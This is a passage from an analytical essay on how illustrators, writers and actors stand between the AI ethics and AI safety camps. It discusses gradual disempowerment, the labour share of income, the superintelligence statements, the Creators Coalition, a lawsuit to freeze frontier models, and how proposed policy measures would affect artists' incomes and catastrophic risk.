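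The Hollywood contracts support his view, because screenwriters and actors won limits on how studios may use AI. But they could strike against a small group of employers. A copywriter with forty small clients on Upwork has no such option, and most of the losses measured so far are among freelancers like her.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments and markets serve ordinary people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because states and companies need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They argue that if AI could do nearly all this work, states and companies would have less reason to care what people want. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, because companies, governments and customers would each hand over work to AI when it was cheaper or better, and anyone who refused would fall behind.

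In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence over the economy and the culture. Human creators might survive in niche markets or by directing AI. Some would make things mainly to suit AI systems, much as video makers now tailor their work to recommendation algorithms. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to obtain food and other necessities because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which people lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford to live.

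In reply to such arguments, *How to Count AIs* (2026) says that the remedies are political, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The example of pensioners supports this view, since they have great political influence in many democracies without having to work. But their governments still depend on younger voters' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Neither example settles the question, because nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

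### One field for all AI harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want to remove the boundary between the two communities. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and data theft, and a footnote gives training on artists' work without consent as an example. They think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. They also point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both appeared in their training data.

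Under the two philosophers' proposal, funders would judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, so artists would not be guaranteed any money. Work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority. It could still come first on its merits, but the philosophers doubt that it would. In effect, everyone would have to fill in the table of probabilities, which would also cover lost commissions and biased software.

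The definition is also narrower than it seems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that holding people accountable for harm is mainly about justice for the victims, which is a different goal from reducing harm. So a project that helps artists keep their pictures out of training sets would count as AI safety, but a lawsuit seeking payment for pictures already used might not.

### Early stage or ordinary automation?

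If Kulveit and colleagues are right, illustrators and copywriters may be among the first to lose economic power that nearly everyone will eventually lose. Alternatively, they may be like the weavers who lost work to power looms. That was terrible for the weavers, but most people still had jobs afterwards.

| What to look at | Early stage of a wider loss | Ordinary automation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
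| Where displaced workers go | AI soon takes their new jobs too | Most eventually find other work | Side jobs such as copywriting are shrinking as well |
| Workers' share of national income | Falls towards zero | May fall, but wages still rise | At a record low in the United States, after a fall that began long before generative AI |
| Bargaining power | Disappears | Survives in some trades | Unions have won contracts, but freelancers have little protection |
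| Who makes popular culture | Mostly AI, with little human control | People, using new tools | AI made 22% of new Pixiv illustrations within weeks of one generator's launch |

The fall in U.S. workers' share of income is weaker evidence of a wider loss than it looks, because most of it came before ChatGPT. Official figures reported in Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) put the share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the start of the decline to 2001 in a speech quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). At least seven of the eleven points had therefore been lost more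 than a decade before ChatGPT came out.

The latest fall, of almost a point in three months, could be the start of a new trend, but one quarter is too little evidence to tell. The economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent growth in American productivity came before AI had much effect, as Eva Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

A falling share of a country's output doesn't have to make workers poorer. If output rises from $100 billion to $150 billion and workers' pay rises from $60 billion to $75 billion, their share drops from 60% to 50%, but they earn 25% more. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes an economic model in which AI lowers workers' share but raises their pay, as long as it can replace them fairly easily, but not too easily. The paper describes this as the realistic case. Kulveit and colleagues would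 answer that wages could rise for years and then collapse as AI takes over the last tasks. If so, rising wages today would not show which view is right.

The figures for culture are also hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the content people consume comes from AI, but the 22% on Pixiv is a share of uploads, many of which may get hardly any views. The threefold rise in new books on Amazon has the same problem.

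So far, most of the evidence on creative work fits ordinary automation. Software took over particular tasks, prices fell, and some artists found work that clients still want done by hand. The effect on writers' side jobs is more worrying. Novelists who can't live on their books have traditionally turned to copywriting or translation, but AI can now do much of that too, whereas a weaver who lost her trade could look for work that no loom could do. If these novelists find steady work as teachers or nurses, their experience will resemble that of earlier displaced workers. If AI shrinks those jobs as well, the gradual disempowerment argument will become much stronger.

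Policy could influence which of these happens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of it to subsidise human work in important fields, much as a levy on AI companies could pay for new books and plays. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They also warn that people who depend on the state for money have less power over the state. An illustrator who gets half her income from a public fund is better off than one with no clients, but a government can cut the fund in a bad year, and by then she may have no work she could threaten to withhold.

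## Where creative workers stand between the two communities

Artists' early campaigns against AI companies were about their own work. In October 2024, thousands of them, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actor Julianne Moore, signed a petition that called training AI on creative works without a license "a major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods (Associated Press, 2024). The petition did not mention catastrophe. A year later, some well-known performers also began signing statements about catastrophic risk, and safety campaigners began talking more about jobs.

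### Two statements, a coalition and a lawsuit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement against superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The signatories wanted a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They included scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, the musician will.i.am, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Gizmodo also lists the musician Grimes.

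Fry and Gordon-Levitt gave different reasons for signing. Fry said superintelligence would be a power that people "could neither understand nor control". Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies", and said this was what big technology companies really meant by superintelligence. But the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company can fill the internet with cheaply made videos without building such a system, so the ban would not stop most of what Gordon-Levitt objects to.

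That December Gordon-Levitt helped found the Creators Coalition on AI with the film-maker Daniel Kwan and others. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists 18 founders and more than 500 initial signatories, including actors, writers, directors, executives and crew. According to The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules*, the coalition has four aims: consent and fair pay for training data, job protection, safeguards against deepfakes, and keeping human creativity central to the work.

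The Creators' Coalition on AI does not oppose all AI. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt blames "unethical business practices" and calls the technology "super exciting". Kwan thinks the unions' talks with studios are useful but leave out the bigger problem, that technology companies decide how everyone gets to use AI. He fears these companies will treat film workers as Uber treated taxi drivers, by starting with low prices and then dictating terms once nobody can compete.

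The founders disagree about how fast AI development should go. In HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, Kwan contrasts people who want to "move fast and break things" with people who want to slow down and get AI right. Gordon-Levitt replies that he usually bristles at slowing down and would rather go fast in a better direction. Kwan agrees that a complete stop isn't viable now.

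The Future of Life Institute also coordinated the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that unions, religious groups, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners worked on it in a series of workshops, and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed it. The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) warns of a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. The declaration's 33 principles include a ban on superintelligence, labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for developers.

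Meredith Whittaker, who once called existential risk from AI a ghost story, also endorsed the declaration. This does not mean she changed her mind, because signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles and may care about some much more than others. For the same reason, SAG-AFTRA's signature is weak evidence that actors worry about superintelligence.

Another signatory, the consumer group Public Citizen, went further in November 2026, when it and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' executives warning of catastrophe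 and comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. None of the five is about lost work or training on creative work, and none of the plaintiffs represents creative workers. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

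The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of new models. This reverses the usual distraction argument, since they blame the technology for the diversion rather than the people who warn about it. They may have had a legal reason to mention the diversion, because California generally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they lost money or property.

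### Why safety campaigners talk about jobs

Some safety campaigners have explained openly why they want to talk about work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to produce a mass movement. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike any in their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety.

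In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

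Because this method forces people to choose, it is good for ranking messages but poor for judging whether any of them works. One theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Losing control of AI ranked low, but around 60% of people were concerned about it in polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about the same as the 57% who were concerned about jobs in the foundation's own five-country survey.

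The test didn't require anyone to sign anything, and the team's focus groups give a reason to doubt that worry about jobs leads to action. Focus group participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An illustrator who loses her clients may take a web design course and never join a campaign.

Safety groups also pay people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

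The Frame Fellowship in California supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of the content they made then was about AI's impact on society. Both workplace automation and catastrophe counted towards that share. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on such content.

Video makers are creative workers too, and some now earn money from videos about AI safety. But $100,000 a month would pay only 60 people $20,000 a year each. Those who are paid also don't necessarily agree that AI threatens human survival. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views, and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

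### The charge of using workers' grievances

Critics could accuse safety campaigners who follow this strategy of using workers' grievances for a different cause. Trippenbach and colleagues make that accusation easy, because they hope concern about everyday harms will create "policy demand" for measures against AI risk, and they consider vivid stories of present harm useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who takes this advice could put a ruined illustrator in an advertisement without finding out how many illustrators have lost work or what would help them.

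Merve Hickok, whose non-profit promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the *Inquirer*'s reporter that the money flowing to opposing camps has polarised the field. As a result, she said, policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. This polarisation could also hurt artists. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House already dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as "doomerism", according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). A senator who would vote for a bill on digital replicas might hesitate if its supporters also wanted to halt AI development.

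The institute replies that lost jobs and lost control have the same cause. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says companies want to build superintelligence, which by definition "can replace every human job". If he is right, a screenwriter and a safety researcher share an interest in stopping those companies. SAG-AFTRA was not tricked, because the ban on superintelligence is the third principle on the list. Groups with different aims often campaign together, which is fine as long as each gets something it wants.

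### What each side gets from five measures

The table compares five measures that people in these campaigns or their allies have proposed.

| Measure | Who asks for it | Effect on an illustrator's income | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid training licences | Creators Coalition | Adds a fee but brings back few commissions | Very small |
| Labels on AI output | Pro-Human Declaration | Helps if her customers prefer human work | Small |
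| Consent for digital replicas | SAG-AFTRA, and the Creators Coalition through its aim of deepfake safeguards | None, unless she also performs | Very small |
| Liability for developers | Pro-Human Declaration | Small, unless it makes clients wary of AI | Possibly large |
| Halt to frontier development | The lawsuit; both statements, for superintelligence only | Brings back no lost work but may prevent some later losses | Possibly very large |

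The charge has some merit. Of the four joint efforts, only the one started by creators seeks payment for the use of work in AI training, and only that one does not seek a halt of any kind. SAG-AFTRA endorsed a declaration that has no principle on paid licences or replicas, the subjects the union has fought hardest over in its own contracts.

Paid licences could give artists a reason to oppose a halt to AI development. Suppose an illustrators' society charges $200 per member each time a developer trains a new model on members' pictures. If five developers each train two models a year, every member gets $2,000 a year, and a halt would end that income. Licences would also do little to slow development. If a developer spends $10 billion on a model, another $500 million for training data would raise the cost by only 5%.

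The declaration includes a right to delete personal data from training sets. This right might help a narrator, whose voice is arguably personal data, but it would rarely cover a published picture of a dragon.

Labels cause the least conflict. The European Union has required AI providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, according to Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They also report that the first fully AI-generated feature to reach cinemas, a Chinese film, failed at the box office in October 2026. This may suggest that audiences care whether a film is AI-generated, but it is weak evidence, since many films made by people fail too.

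OpenAI and Anthropic now mark their output, but they give their detection tools only to approved researchers and organisations, such as regulators and news media. An illustrator who suspects a rival of selling generated pictures as hand-drawn can't use the tools to check. As for catastrophic risks, a label might make it harder to fool people with a fake presidential speech, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a power grid.

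**Consent for replicas** matters a great deal to some actors but hardly at all to illustrators, who want to protect their style and usually don't sell their likeness. A consent rule would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because someone planning to start a war by cloning a general's voice would ignore it. Safety campaigners therefore have little reason to spend time on it, though it doesn't conflict with their goals.

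The two groups mean different things by liability. The declaration would make developers and deployers liable for defects, inadequate safety controls and misleading claims about what a system can do. But an illustrator usually loses a client because the generator works, so she would have nobody to sue on those grounds.

She might benefit indirectly if clients were liable for the pictures they generate. Suppose a magazine can pay her $600 for a picture or generate one for $20. A 1% chance of a $20,000 legal claim would add an average of $200 to the cost of generating it, so the magazine would still use the generator. A 5% chance would add $1,000, making it cheaper to hire her.

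Liability does more to reduce catastrophic risk, because it gives developers a reason to be careful. But no court can make a company pay more than it has. The complaint in the November lawsuit cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Very large claims could also bankrupt a developer that still owed money to artists.

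A halt to training would reduce catastrophic risk the most, provided that it worked and companies in other countries did not carry on. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida asked a court to restrict them. But like the pause proposed in 2023, a halt would not help an illustrator whose clients are happy with the generators already on sale.

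A halt would do more for people whom AI can't yet replace, such as supporting actors. But to protect them, it would have to cover better video generators. A ban on superintelligence would not, because software can generate a convincing actor without outperforming humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute says it wants "controllable AI tools" to continue. A company barred from building superintelligence might move its engineers to video, which could reduce the risk of catastrophe but put more actors out of work.

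The lawsuit might help actors more, since it targets new models in general. If a judge accepted that deploying systems that hack computers is unlawful, the ruling might also apply to some models already on sale, though probably not to a simple image generator.

### Workers who welcome the tools

Many creative workers want to use generative AI but object to how companies build or sell it. The Creators Coalition recognises AI's "capacity to unlock genuine creative progress" (quoted in downthetubes, *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*). Kwan points out that film-makers have used forms of AI to simulate crowds since at least *The Lord of the Rings*.

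Creative workers who use generative AI can find it easier to agree with safety campaigners than with other artists. An illustrator who generates her backgrounds with AI loses nothing if a government bans superintelligence, but licence fees could make her software more expensive and a compulsory label could put off some of her customers. A film-maker who is waiting for better video generators would have more reason to oppose the lawsuit.

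Some creative workers use AI without welcoming it. Luccioni and LaCroix describe video game artists whose employers force them to use it to work faster. Authors whom readers suspect of using AI have lost book deals and even jobs. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, this has disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors, and the risk of false accusation is higher for new authors who don't yet have a recognisable style. A writer whose employer requires her to use AI may therefore hide it from readers who would object.

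### Workers who reject both communities

Other artists refuse to use AI at all. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a survey in which 85% of artists refused, and they describe a "massive rejection" by the artistic community. The figure appears to come from the survey by Jiang and colleagues, whose respondents were probably not typical, so it is likely too high for creative workers in general.

Luccioni and LaCroix ask what people mean when they say they are against "AI". The term can refer to a method, a product, a field of research or an imaginary future machine. Protest posters have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on how much water chatbots use. An illustrator who paints an anti-AI slogan on a wall probably means image generators, and may not object to software that finds tumours in scans.

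Like Bender and other critics of hype, they think treating all this as one powerful thing helps the companies that protesters oppose. They call the result an inverted moral panic because the heads of AI companies exaggerate the threat from their own products, whereas in a classic moral panic politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from some marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix also make the distraction argument, though Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave it little support as far as public concern goes.

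Their advice to be specific is sound. A magazine that promises to use "no AI" may not know whether it can still use software to remove dust from a photograph, but "no generated pictures" is a rule its art editor can follow. The idea of a panic is harder to accept, because it assumes the fear exceeds the danger, which is what the two communities disagree about.

The November lawsuit also complicates the claim that alarm about AI benefits the companies. Executives' warnings may have attracted investors, but the plaintiffs are now using them as evidence that development should be shut down.

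Luccioni and LaCroix want courts to apply existing laws, such as copyright and consumer protection, to AI companies. They also want new laws aimed at specific uses, better public understanding of how AI systems differ, and more disclosure of how these systems harm workers and the environment. Better public understanding would do little to help an illustrator, because a client may know how an image generator works and still choose it because it is cheaper.

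An illustrator who distrusts both communities can still support a narrow demand. The 2024 petition opposed only unlicensed training, so people could sign it without having an opinion on extinction or on AI as a whole.
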